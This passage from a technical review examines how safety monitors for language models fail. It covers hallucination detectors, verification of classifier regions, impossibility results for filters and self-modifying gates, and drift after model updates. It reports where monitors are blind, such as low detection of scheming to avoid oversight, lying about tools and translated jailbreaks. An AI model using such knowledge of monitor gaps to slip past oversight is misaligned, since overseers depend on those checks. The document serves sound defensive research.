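The abstract's comparison with a language model also needs correcting. The judge with the 7% false alarm rate was the smaller GPT-4o-mini, not GPT-4 as the abstract says. It detected only 67% of the hallucinations, so the abstract compares false alarms at two different detection rates. At 67% detection, the three-part score had about 78% false alarms, or 60% by the calculation above, which is still far worse than the judge. But the judge would have failed the 95% detection target set for the other methods, and it had no threshold to lower because Sinha told it to answer only "faithful" or "hallucination".

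The judge's 7% false alarm rate is also uncertain. It comes from about 100 faithful responses and has a 95% confidence interval of 3.4% to 13.7%, while an appendix gives 11%. The revision lists an F1 of 0.91 for the judge, but at a 7% false alarm rate, that would require a detection rate of about 89%, not 67%. The judge's estimated cost also rose between versions, from about 10 cents to 15 dollars per 1,000 responses.

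In the first version's own averages, hallucinated texts score higher than faithful ones on both WikiBio and HaluEval, which contradicts its claim that the relationship between score and hallucination reverses on WikiBio. The 50% false alarm rate is also weak evidence for a reversal, because 92% of WikiBio's texts contain hallucinations. A test set of 100 such texts would have only eight faithful ones, and four false alarms among eight are consistent with a true rate from 16% to 84%.

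### How HaluEval's errors were made

The wrong answers in HaluEval are artificial. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the correct answer and a source passage, and told it to write an answer that sounds plausible but is false. ChatGPT did this in two ways for each question and then picked the more plausible result. Sinha, however, presents HaluEval as a sample of real hallucinations and contrasts it with the artificial answer swaps. He argues that training on human preferences has made language models' mistakes so plausible that embeddings cannot distinguish them from the truth.

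In one HaluEval example, the correct answer is "U.S. Highway 60" and the false one is "U.S. Highway 70". Similarity scores probably separate such pairs poorly. But the false answers are plausible because of the instructions used to generate them and the way they were selected, so the result is not evidence about the mistakes models make unprompted. HaluEval also includes 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, and human reviewers found hallucinations in 977 of them. Sinha's method compares each response with a source passage, which these replies lack, so it presumably could not be applied to them.

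People wrote HaluEval's correct answers, which came from existing datasets, so a trained classifier can find the false answers without checking any facts. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the wrong answers are 11.6 tokens longer on average, and that a rule that picks the shorter answer scores 95.9 out of 100. A classifier that only counted the words in each answer reached an AUC of 0.966. The researchers excluded HaluEval from their tests for these reasons.

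*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that length alone can reveal hallucinations, both in HaluEval and in ordinary model outputs, and suggests a general link between wordiness and error. But at least some of the difference in HaluEval arises because the instructions allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the correct one, which is often only a word or two long.

Sinha's detector could not easily take advantage of these differences. It had no length feature, and its main version averaged three scores without training on labels. The revision trained a logistic regression on those scores rather than on the embeddings, which raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.83 but left the false alarm rate at 100%. Sinha concludes that the failure is fundamental to semantic features, but the experiments cover only similarity, entailment and word overlap. An embedding classifier trained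 on HaluEval might score well, if only because the embeddings reflect who wrote the answer.

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) trained a linear classifier on similar features, namely the outputs of two language-inference models, text lengths and measures of word overlap. On the same benchmark, HaluEval's questions, the classifier detected 97.4% of the hallucinations, and 98.4% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that implies a false alarm rate of about 1.6%. Sinha reports a rate of 57% for his own imitation of this method.

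The question-answering result may owe as much to HaluEval as to the classifier. Goswami and Kurra tested removing lengths and word overlap only on summaries, where F1 fell by 1.3 points, so it is unclear how much the question-answering result depends on those features. The same features did much worse on HaluEval's summaries and dialogues, where the classifiers detected 85% and 78% of the hallucinations, with calculated false alarm rates of 34% and 32%.

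RAGTruth is a fairer test than HaluEval because language models wrote both its faithful and its hallucinated responses. Sinha's 88% false alarm rate on RAGTruth comes from only 65 faithful responses, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 94.5%, and a reversed decision rule could have inflated it. It is still better evidence that similarity scores fail on errors models make unprompted than the 100% rate on HaluEval is. Sinha did not train a classifier on the RAGTruth embeddings, so we don't know whether one could meet the same detection target with fewer false alarms.

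## Formal verification and impossibility proofs

A calibrated threshold limits errors on average over texts like those in the calibration set. Formal verification tries to prove the stronger claim that a classifier is right about every input in some region, including untested inputs. Impossibility proofs show that no monitor of a certain kind can meet a certain standard. Both kinds of proof depend on assumptions that often fit text badly.

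### Checking a region of vectors

Verification tools for image classifiers usually check that slight changes to a picture's pixels don't change its label. Text has no obvious equivalent of a slight pixel change, since changing one word can reverse the meaning. The tools also have to bound each layer's output, and for a deep language model the bounds become too loose to be useful. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by verifying only the classifier's last layer. This layer takes a vector $\mathbf{x}$ that represents the whole text and computes $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The same check would therefore work on an embedding classifier that uses logistic regression.

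Kezins and colleagues collect the vectors of known harmful texts and draw a box around them, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each coordinate. Because $\sigma$ always increases, the lowest score in the box is at the point where $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is lowest, which means taking the lower limit of every coordinate with a positive weight and the upper limit of every coordinate with a negative one:

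$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i l_i + \sum_{i:\,w_i<0} w_i u_i$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box. In an invented example with two coordinates, the weights are 2 and −1 and the offset is 0.5. If the first coordinate runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the score is lowest at (1, 1), where $z_{\min}=1.5$ and the score is 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, the whole box is therefore flagged. At 0.9, the box has a hole, meaning a vector in the harmful region that the classifier misses. The calculation is exact and takes one pass over the coordinates.

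Their second method replaces the box with a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the harmful vectors. A weighted sum of jointly normal coordinates is itself normal, so for a component with mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ and covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c$, the share that scores above the threshold $\tau$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_c+b-\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_c\,\mathbf{w}}}\right)$$

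The average over the components, weighted by their size, is what Kezins and colleagues call certified coverage.

### Three classifiers, all with holes

Kezins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B as safety classifiers. They built the regions from 10,000 harmful records in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They then used 100 harmful and 100 harmless records to choose two thresholds for each classifier. One balances false positives and false negatives, and the other is low enough to catch all 100 harmful records. The two thresholds are the same for Llama.

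Every box configuration had a hole at both thresholds, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones around clusters. The mixtures gave more varied results:

| Classifier | AUC | Measured detection, balanced threshold | Certified coverage, balanced threshold | Certified coverage, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
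| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

GPT-2 has the highest certified coverage at the balanced threshold, even though it separates the classes worst in testing. Kezins and colleagues interpret BERT's 55% coverage as a weakness that ordinary testing missed. But this figure depends only on the mean and spread of the 10,000 scores before $\sigma$ is applied, because BERT's mixture has a single component with a full covariance matrix. The method fits a bell curve to those scores and calculates the share of the curve above the threshold. Counting the records above the threshold would have given the same kind of figure without assuming a bell curve.

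BERT's 100% is also rounded. One of the harmful records used to fit the mixture scored 0.070, below the low threshold of 0.13, so the classifier misses at least that record.

The single-box result was certain in advance because the box encloses every harmful record used to build it, including some that scored below both thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Kezins and colleagues cite these scores as confirmation that the holes are real. The scores do show real misses or doubtful labels (one of the two published examples pairs a list of sexist statements with an unrelated reply about news articles). But an operator could find the same misses, along with their texts, by running the classifier on the records.

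### What a hole says about real text

A box can have a hole even if the classifier catches every harmful text. Suppose the vectors have 768 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a range from −4 to 4 among harmful texts. If every weight is $1/\sqrt{768}$ and the offset is 10, the values of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and practically every harmful text scores above 0.99. At the corner of the box where all 768 coordinates equal −4, the value is about −101. That corner counts as a hole in the calculation, although no harmful text comes near it. Kezins and colleagues rotate the axes to make the box fit more tightly, which would not help here because the coordinates are already uncorrelated.

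Most points in a box are not the embedding of any text. An encoder that reads at most 512 tokens can produce only finitely many vectors, while the box contains infinitely many points. If the system rescales embeddings to length 1, most points in the box do not have that length. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn a hole back into a prompt. The reconstruction attacks described earlier started from the embeddings of real texts, but an arbitrary corner of a box may not correspond to any text.

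An operator would learn more from a box without a hole, because the classifier would then flag every real text whose vector falls inside. Harmful texts outside the box would still not be covered, and Llama's single box contained only 23% of the harmful records held back for testing. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the harmful test records but also about half of the harmless ones (44% or 65%, depending on how one reads the reported precision of 56%). A classifier that passed the check on this box would have to flag all of those harmless texts.

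In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) use a learned safe set to correct a model's hidden states as it generates text. Their system, BarrierSteer, defines the set with small neural networks trained on hidden states. When a state falls outside the set, a formula gives the smallest correction that moves it back towards the set. They prove that, under a local approximation of how the state changes between tokens, a state in the set stays there and a state outside moves towards it.

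The proof concerns the learned set, which may not match what people consider safe. Tran and colleagues say that the guarantee depends on the learned boundaries capturing the intended property, and that it applies to hidden states "rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text". Like those of any classifier, the boundaries come from labelled examples, and the labels are coarse because every token in an unsafe response counts as unsafe.

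In tests on Gemma-2-9B, BarrierSteer reduced the average success rate of nine standard attacks from 19.5% to 0%. An attack optimised against the defended model still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 70% against the undefended model, and the result varied widely between training runs.

### A theorem about self-modifying systems

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) considers a system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. At step $n$, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability $\delta_n$ and a safe one with probability $a_n$. For a text monitor, $\delta_n$ corresponds to the share of problematic replies it misses and $a_n$ to the share of acceptable replies it lets through.

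Scrivens asks for two things at once:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\delta_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}a_n = \infty$$

The first condition keeps the expected number of unsafe changes finite, however long the system runs. The second means that the gate never effectively stops accepting improvements. One way to meet the first condition is a power-law schedule, which requires $\delta_n\le c/n^p$ for some $p>1$, so the gate becomes stricter at every step.

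The theorem states that under any such schedule a classifier fails the second condition, provided that the safe and unsafe distributions overlap. The formal version of overlap is that any set with zero probability under unsafe changes also has zero probability under safe ones. A further condition limits how extreme the likelihood ratio can be. Hölder's inequality then gives, at every step,

$$a_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\,\beta}$$

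with $\beta$ below 1 but large enough that $p\beta>1$. If $\delta_n=1/n^2$ and $\beta=2/3$, for example, $a_n$ is at most $C/n^{4/3}$, and the sum of these terms is finite.

The theorem depends on the restriction to power laws. With $\delta_n = 1/(n\ln^2 n)$, starting at $n=2$, the total risk is finite but the theorem does not apply. If the features follow two normal distributions with equal variance, the best classifier meets both conditions. Its $a_n$ exceeds $\delta_n$ by a factor that grows faster than any power of $\ln n$, so the second sum is infinite. The theorem therefore does not show that finite risk and unbounded benefit are incompatible in general.

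Scrivens acknowledges this exception and adds a limit for finite runs. If the distributions are normal with means $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, and the $\delta_n$ over $N$ steps may add up to at most $B$, the largest possible sum of the $a_n$ is

$$N\cdot\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big)$$

For $\Delta=1$ and $B=1$, this is about 9 for 100 steps and only 87 for a million.

### What carries over to text monitoring

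A text monitor usually has a fixed threshold, so it does not follow a schedule of this kind. If it detects 80% of problematic replies and 1 reply in 1,000 is problematic, it misses about 200 problematic replies per million. As it processes more replies, the total number of misses and the number of good answers that reach users both grow without limit.

An operator may be able to accept that, because a missed reply does not normally alter the model or the monitor. Scrivens wants the total risk to stay finite because an unsafe change to a self-modifying system can persist and affect every later step. Operators of text monitors rarely have the goal that the theorem rules out.

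The single-step inequality does carry over, although Scrivens describes it as standard. In the earlier example, where the mean scores are two standard deviations apart, a monitor that misses 10% of problematic replies can let through 76% of acceptable ones. If the operator lowers the miss rate to 0.1%, only 14% of acceptable replies get through.

### Does verification escape the theorem?

Scrivens concludes that self-improving systems need gates based on verification rather than classification. His example of a verifier starts from parameters $\theta_0$ that are known to be safe with some margin $m$, such as those of a robot controller that stays at least $m$ from every obstacle. Suppose each unit of distance the parameters move can shift the robot's path by at most $L$. Every set of parameters closer to $\theta_0$ than $r=m/L$ is then safe, at least in the situations covered by the margin,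 and the gate accepts only those. It therefore accepts some safe changes and no unsafe ones.

According to Scrivens, no classifier can rule out unsafe changes and still accept safe ones. If the set of changes a classifier accepts has zero probability under the distribution of unsafe changes, then by the overlap assumption it also has zero probability under the distribution of safe changes.

But the verifier also accepts a set, one with zero probability under unsafe changes and positive probability under safe ones. The overlap assumption rules out such a set. The verifier therefore avoids the theorem's limit only by violating this assumption, and a classifier that violated it could do the same. In fact, the verifier is a classifier by Scrivens's own definition, because it computes one feature, the distance from $\theta_0$, and compares it with a threshold.

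The assumption that safe and unsafe changes overlap cannot hold for the full parameters, because in Scrivens's setup the parameters determine whether a change is safe. Overlap can arise only when a gate reduces the parameters to a few features and safe and unsafe changes end up with the same values. An encoder loses information in the same way when it gives a problematic sentence and an acceptable one the same vector. Scrivens lists separable distributions and regions verified in advance among the exceptions to his theorem, and the verifier relies on such a region.

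The remaining difference is that the verifier has a proof that its region contains nothing unsafe, whereas a trained classifier learns its boundary only from examples. A comparable proof for text would have to establish how far an embedding can move from that of a safe reply before the reply could be harmful. The instructions to withhold and to administer the study drug had a cosine similarity of 0.96, so that distance would have to be very small. The nearest practical equivalent may be a chatbot that can send only replies from an approved list.

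### The companion experiments

Scrivens tested the contrast in a second paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026). The main system was a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 classifier gates failed the two conditions. One deep network had 100% training accuracy, but its acceptance probabilities in the test added up to 52 for unsafe changes and 66 for safe ones.

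These failures only weakly support the theorem. The theorem is about gates that become stricter, but most of these gates kept a fixed threshold, and any constant error rate adds up to infinity over an endless run. Ten of the classifiers also received all 240 parameters, so the overlap assumption is false for them. Their errors show that the safe region was hard to learn from 1,000 examples.

The verifier accepted all 500 changes proposed to it, and all 500 were safe. However, Scrivens tested it on much smaller changes than those given to the classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.00033 per parameter instead of 0.01. A gate that accepted every change would have scored just as well on this test. The verifier accepted no changes at the classifiers' scale.

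Scrivens also ran the verifier while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a 7.6-billion-parameter language model. Of the 200 training steps, it accepted 158 on distance alone and sent the other 42 to a safety test of 10 adversarial prompts, which they all passed. In a second run, the test had 50 prompts. The verifier sent 49 steps to it, and 20 failed. The final model also failed, with a score of 0.98.

Scrivens maintains that the guarantee does not depend on the test used. The final result is hard to reconcile with that claim unless the run kept a change that the test had rejected. For a model of this size, $L$ was estimated from samples rather than proven as a bound. If the score is the share of prompts passed, as seems likely from the figures, it changes in jumps of two percentage points, and no finite $L$ can bound a jump.

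### When the filter has too little computing power

The limits discussed so far come from what the monitor observes or how its developer built it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study limits that come from computing time. They assume that there are time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but which take a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers often make this type of assumption.

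Ball and colleagues' main result concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the language model and cannot inspect its weights. The filters must also let innocent prompts through, and there must be many different innocent prompts. They prove that, under these conditions, some language models have harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

A separate theorem covers filters that read both the prompt and the reply, which is closer to runtime monitoring. It allows the filter more computing time than the model, as long as the filter cannot break cryptography, but assumes that neither can directly measure how harmful a reply is. Under these assumptions, there are models whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore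 matters less for insults than for, say, a long business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers.

The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), argues that the gap in computing power is realistic because safety filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect. An embedding classifier is an extreme case of this gap. Both theorems apply to it because it is an external filter that takes only text as input.

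Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety. Their proofs support this only as a claim about guarantees for every possible model. They show that some models, which have unusual behaviour built into them, defeat every efficient filter. Neither these proofs nor the theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* gives an error rate for an ordinary chatbot and ordinary traffic.

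The Bayes error is a different kind of limit because it holds at any computing power, and only more information can lower it. In the result about prompts, the harmful and innocent prompts are different texts with different effects, so a filter with enough time and a copy of the model could tell them apart by running each one and examining what the model does. The Bayes error can therefore be zero even when every fast filter is close to chance.

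In Xu's split, the total variation distance $\text{TV}$ is then near 1, but the largest difference any fast filter can achieve, $\text{TV}_{\mathcal{H}}$, is near 0. A more powerful monitor could recover almost all of the 50 missing points of balanced accuracy.

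## What happens when the text or the encoder changes

A monitor's error rates apply to the texts and vectors on which its developer measured them. After deployment, users bring new topics, and companies replace the monitored model or the encoder. How much these changes affect the error rates depends partly on whether the monitor uses embeddings from a separate encoder or the monitored model's own hidden states.

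### Four kinds of change

| Change | Embedding classifier with a separate encoder | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| New topics or languages | Unfamiliar texts | Unfamiliar texts |
| New version of the monitored model | Different replies, but the same vector for the same text | Different replies, and a different vector for the same text |
| New version of the encoder | A different vector for the same text | No effect |
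| Text written to avoid detection | Misleading texts | Misleading texts |

When a company updates the monitored model, an embedding classifier with a fixed encoder has the advantage that its weights still match the encoder's vectors. But it can lose accuracy, because the new model may write in a different style or fail in different ways. A classifier that had learned to treat the old model's style as a sign of harm would make more mistakes. If the new model misbehaves more or less often, the best threshold also changes.

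Someone who writes text to avoid detection may defeat either design, and accuracy on ordinary text does not predict how often this will happen.

### Failures missing from the training data

A developer cannot collect examples of failures that nobody has foreseen. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) simulates this situation by leaving known failures out of the training data. Its benchmark, MOOD, has about 85,000 labelled training conversations. A language model wrote the replies at different levels of harmfulness, and a second model scored them to produce the labels. The test data contain seven kinds of failure that are not in the training data.

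The researchers fine-tuned language models as safety classifiers and set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives detection rates for classifiers built from Gemma 2 9B. For the last column, they also trained the classifiers on the six kinds of failure not being tested.

| Failure | Standard training | Other six kinds added |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful replies | 90.8% | not reported |
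| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| Scheming to avoid oversight | 37.1% | 81.6% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 40.7% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.9% |

With standard training, the average over the seven unfamiliar failures is 31%. The paper's figure of 38.8% includes the familiar failures. The classifier did best on replies that try to control the user, which may look more like the harmful replies in its training data. It missed nearly all the insecure code and nearly all the deception about tools, where a false claim that a tool worked can look just like a true one.

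Adding the other kinds of failure to the training data raised the average to 52%. Feng and colleagues are cautious about this gain because some of the seven kinds resemble each other, especially the two about tools. To account for this, they also trained six classifiers with one added kind each and counted the failures that at least one of the six flagged. That share averaged 47%, which suggests that training on all six kinds together adds little. The comparison probably understates the benefit of varied training data, though, because each of the six classifiers falsely flags 1% of safe conversations, and together they could flag up to 6%.

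Using a larger model helped less. Among classifiers built from Qwen2.5 with standard training, the average over the seven failures rose from 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters to 28.5% with 32 billion.

MOOD shows that a classifier can detect nine in ten familiar failures and almost none of another kind at the same threshold. It did not test embedding classifiers, so the rates do not transfer to them. But an embedding classifier also learns what counts as harmful from its labels, and there is no obvious reason it would avoid the same problem.

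### Attacks in other languages

Multilingual encoders are supposed to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested whether this lets a monitor with only English examples detect attacks in Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Their codebook holds the embeddings of 13,811 English attack prompts. The score of a new prompt $x$ with embedding $\mathbf{e}(x)$ is its highest cosine similarity to any entry:

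$$s(x)=\max_{\mathbf{c}\in C}\;\mathbf{e}(x)\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

All vectors have length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine. The method uses labels to choose the codebook and the threshold but does not train a classifier.

The researchers translated four sets of test prompts with two machine translation systems. These are the detection rates for the encoder BGE-M3 at a false alarm rate of about 1%:

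| Test set | English | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same source as the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| 2. Another set of prompt injections | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| 3. JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| 4. AEGIS 2.0 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

Translation usually lowered detection, but much less than switching to a different test set did. On AEGIS 2.0, detection was slightly higher after translation, though it was poor in every language. Many unsafe prompts in AEGIS have no close match in the codebook, because the codebook contains attempts to override a model's instructions and AEGIS covers harmful content in general.

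A trained classifier can do better than the codebook on the same material. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained hidden-state probes on AEGIS 2.0 prompts, and the probes detected 37% to 42% of the unsafe ones at a 1% false alarm rate. The codebook's low rates therefore do not establish a limit on trained embedding classifiers, though the probes had the advantage of training on prompts from the same dataset.

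Alanova and colleagues also report that their filter reduced successful attacks on the first test set by 96% on average, which is impossible at a 1% false alarm rate. Of 500 attack prompts in one Russian translation, 214 succeeded against a Qwen model without the filter and 5 succeeded with it. A filter that detects 22% of the prompts would block only about 110, so it could not have stopped 209 successful attacks. The researchers propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages, but a threshold of 0.67 already flagged 34.5% of the safe prompts in this translation. (The paper also gives conflicting AUCs for the second test set, such as 0.854 and 0.985 for the same Russian prompts.)

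### A simulated collapse

Sahoo and colleagues make a much stronger claim about model updates, reporting that changing a model's vectors by about 1 degree can lower a safety classifier's performance to chance while its confidence stays high. They used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that crowdworkers rated for toxicity. For each comment, they took a Qwen model's hidden state at the last token and rescaled it to length 1. A logistic regression classifier trained on 7,000 of these vectors had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90 on unaltered test vectors.

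To imitate updates, they altered the test vectors and left the classifier unchanged. They tried random noise that differed for each text, a shift in the same direction for all texts, and a partial rotation of the space, with $\sigma$ setting the size of each alteration. At $\sigma=0.028$ the AUC was 0.50, and it stayed near that level as $\sigma$ increased.

Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence (the probability it gave to its own decision) fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. According to the paper, the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who tracked only average confidence might not notice the failure. The exact share is uncertain because the paper also reports confident wrong answers on 38.4% of all test texts, which would be about 80% of the errors at that accuracy.

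Sahoo and colleagues also compared a base model with an instruction-tuned one, which was trained further to follow instructions. The share of comments closer to the average vector of the wrong class was 12.3% in the base model and 18.7% in the instruction-tuned model. They conclude that alignment training makes toxic text harder to separate from safe text. However, the base model has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned model has 4 billion, so size or other differences between the models could explain the result.

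### Checking the simulation

The random noise was much larger than 1 degree. It adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the 896 coordinates. At $\sigma=0.02$, the total length of the noise is about

$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.60$$

The original vector has length 1 and the noise is nearly at right angles to it, so the angle between the old and new vectors is about $\arctan(0.60)=31°$. An angle of 1 degree would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.0006. The three alterations differ greatly in size at the same $\sigma$:

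| Alteration | Angle at $\sigma=0.02$ | Angle at $\sigma=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 31° | 77° |
| Shared shift | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| Partial rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

It is therefore surprising that the paper reports AUCs of 0.46 to 0.52 for all three at the largest setting. The result for the shared shift is especially hard to explain. If every vector moves by $\sigma\mathbf{v}$, the linear score becomes

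$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{e}+\sigma\mathbf{v})+b = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}+b)+\sigma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

The last term is the same for every text, so neither the ranking nor the AUC changes. Standardising the coordinates before classification, as the researchers did, does not change this. Rescaling the shifted vectors to length 1 has only a small effect, because their lengths are nearly equal. A shared shift can push many scores across a fixed threshold and sharply reduce accuracy, but it should barely change the AUC. An error in the code could explain the reported collapse.

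The paper's theoretical explanation does not predict a collapse either. It assumes a typical score of 1 or −1 and score noise with a variance of $896\times0.02^2=0.358$, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79. At that ratio, noise reverses a typical decision only about 5% of the time, because it must exceed 1 in the wrong direction ($\Phi(-\sqrt{2.79})\approx 5\%$), yet the paper states that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3. Even at a ratio of 1, the figure the paper suggests elsewhere, noise would reverse only 16% of typical decisions.

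A large loss under random noise is still plausible. In a vector of length 1 with 896 dimensions, the typical size of a coordinate is only 0.033, so noise of 0.02 per coordinate could obscure much of the signal. Such a loss would show that the classifier fails on badly corrupted input, but not that model updates corrupt the input this badly. Sahoo and colleagues tested no real update and acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

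Even a correct simulation of this kind would concern probes rather than classifiers with a separate encoder.

### Real updates

Losses in ranking are smaller in studies of actual changes to models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two chat models, changed the models in up to 12 ways and tested the old probes on the new hidden states. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, reduced AUC by at least 0.05 in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, with median losses of about 0.04 to 0.06. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for refusals were the most stable.

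Fine-tuning can make a probe less reliable, though the typical loss of 0.04 is much smaller than a drop to chance. Duan found that retraining on the updated model's hidden states recovered most of the loss. The hidden states still contained the relevant information, but in a somewhat different direction.

*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) covers a much longer period of training. A probe trained 400,000 steps into the training of the language model Apertus-8B still had an AUC of 0.74 at 2,627,000 steps, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained at that later point. These probes predict how well a model will do on a task rather than whether a text is safe.

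The threshold may be the more serious problem. Shire and Kim tested 16 updates between publicly released models or successive stages of their training. They trained a logistic regression on the old model's hidden states, set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, and applied both, unchanged, to the new model. The table gives three of the results.

| Update | AUC | False alarm rate after | Detection rate |
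|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat model | 0.917 → 0.911 | 15.1% | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral 7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | about 0.06% | 74% → 37% |
| Llama 3 8B chat model to Llama 3.1 | 0.981 → 0.981 | about 2.3% | 77% → 84% |

The AUC hardly changed in any of them. The first update would have given an operator far too many false alarms. The second would have halved the detection rate, and the only visible sign would have been fewer alarms.

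If the scores of acceptable texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. An update that adds 1.3 to every score raises this rate to 15% at the same threshold, but leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged. The shared shift in the simulation should have had this effect. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. By allowing for changes in both the mean and the spread, Shire and Kim reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 test cases.

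In the study's main comparison, the false alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 cases (two updates appear twice, with different data). Eight of the 11 were in the first group, which consists mostly of base models becoming chat models, a bigger change than an operator of an existing chatbot would normally face. The second group consists mostly of updates from one chat model or training stage to the next, and the rate changed that much in three of its nine cases. The study tested only prompts, and only open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

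Neither study replaced a separate text encoder. The calculation about shifted scores would apply there too.

### What an operator can do

Using one version of the encoder keeps the vectors from changing, but an operator who rents an encoder may lose access to that version. The developer then has to embed the labelled texts again and retrain the classifier.

Search systems have a harder version of this problem because they may store millions of embeddings. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) avoids re-embedding everything by learning a map from the new encoder's vectors to the old one's. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), this achieves 95% to 99% of the search performance of full re-embedding. That result does not show that an old classifier would work on mapped vectors, and the evidence from probes is mixed. Duan's maps repaired all 111 damaged probes to which the test applied, judged by AUC.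 Shire and Kim's maps also preserved the AUC, but in their first group the false alarm rate was still wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine cases with one type of map and in six of nine with another.

Another approach describes each text by its similarity to a fixed set of reference texts instead of by its raw coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that some probes built this way were more robust than standard ones when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models. A developer could try the same approach with a new encoder, but would still have to check the threshold.

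After the vectors change, the operator can rerun stored texts and count the alarms. For Shire and Kim's first group, which covers many layers of each model, this count identified 93.6% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the other cases. A check based on AUC identified only 1.9% of the affected cases.

An operator who switches to a new monitored model needs replies from that model to test the classifier, because stored texts always get the same scores when the encoder is fixed. People then have to label some of the replies, since a change in the number of alarms could come from a change in either the classifier's errors or the number of real problems. A sample of 100 problematic replies gives a detection rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to notice a fall from 74% to 37% but not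 one from 74% to 70%.

If the ranking is still good, resetting the threshold may be enough. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores. In their first group, this brought the average false alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the first Mistral update in the table, detection was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset. The harmless texts also have to resemble current traffic, for the same reason that calibration requires exchangeability.

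Different languages may need different thresholds. On Alanova and colleagues' first test set, a false alarm rate near 1% required a threshold of 0.79 for English but 0.73 to 0.75 for the translations. Their method also needs recalibration whenever the operator adds known attacks to the codebook, because a new entry can raise a text's highest similarity but never lower it. When they expanded the codebook from a quarter of its entries to all of them, detection of English attacks rose from 95% to 98%, but false alarms rose from 63% to 80%.

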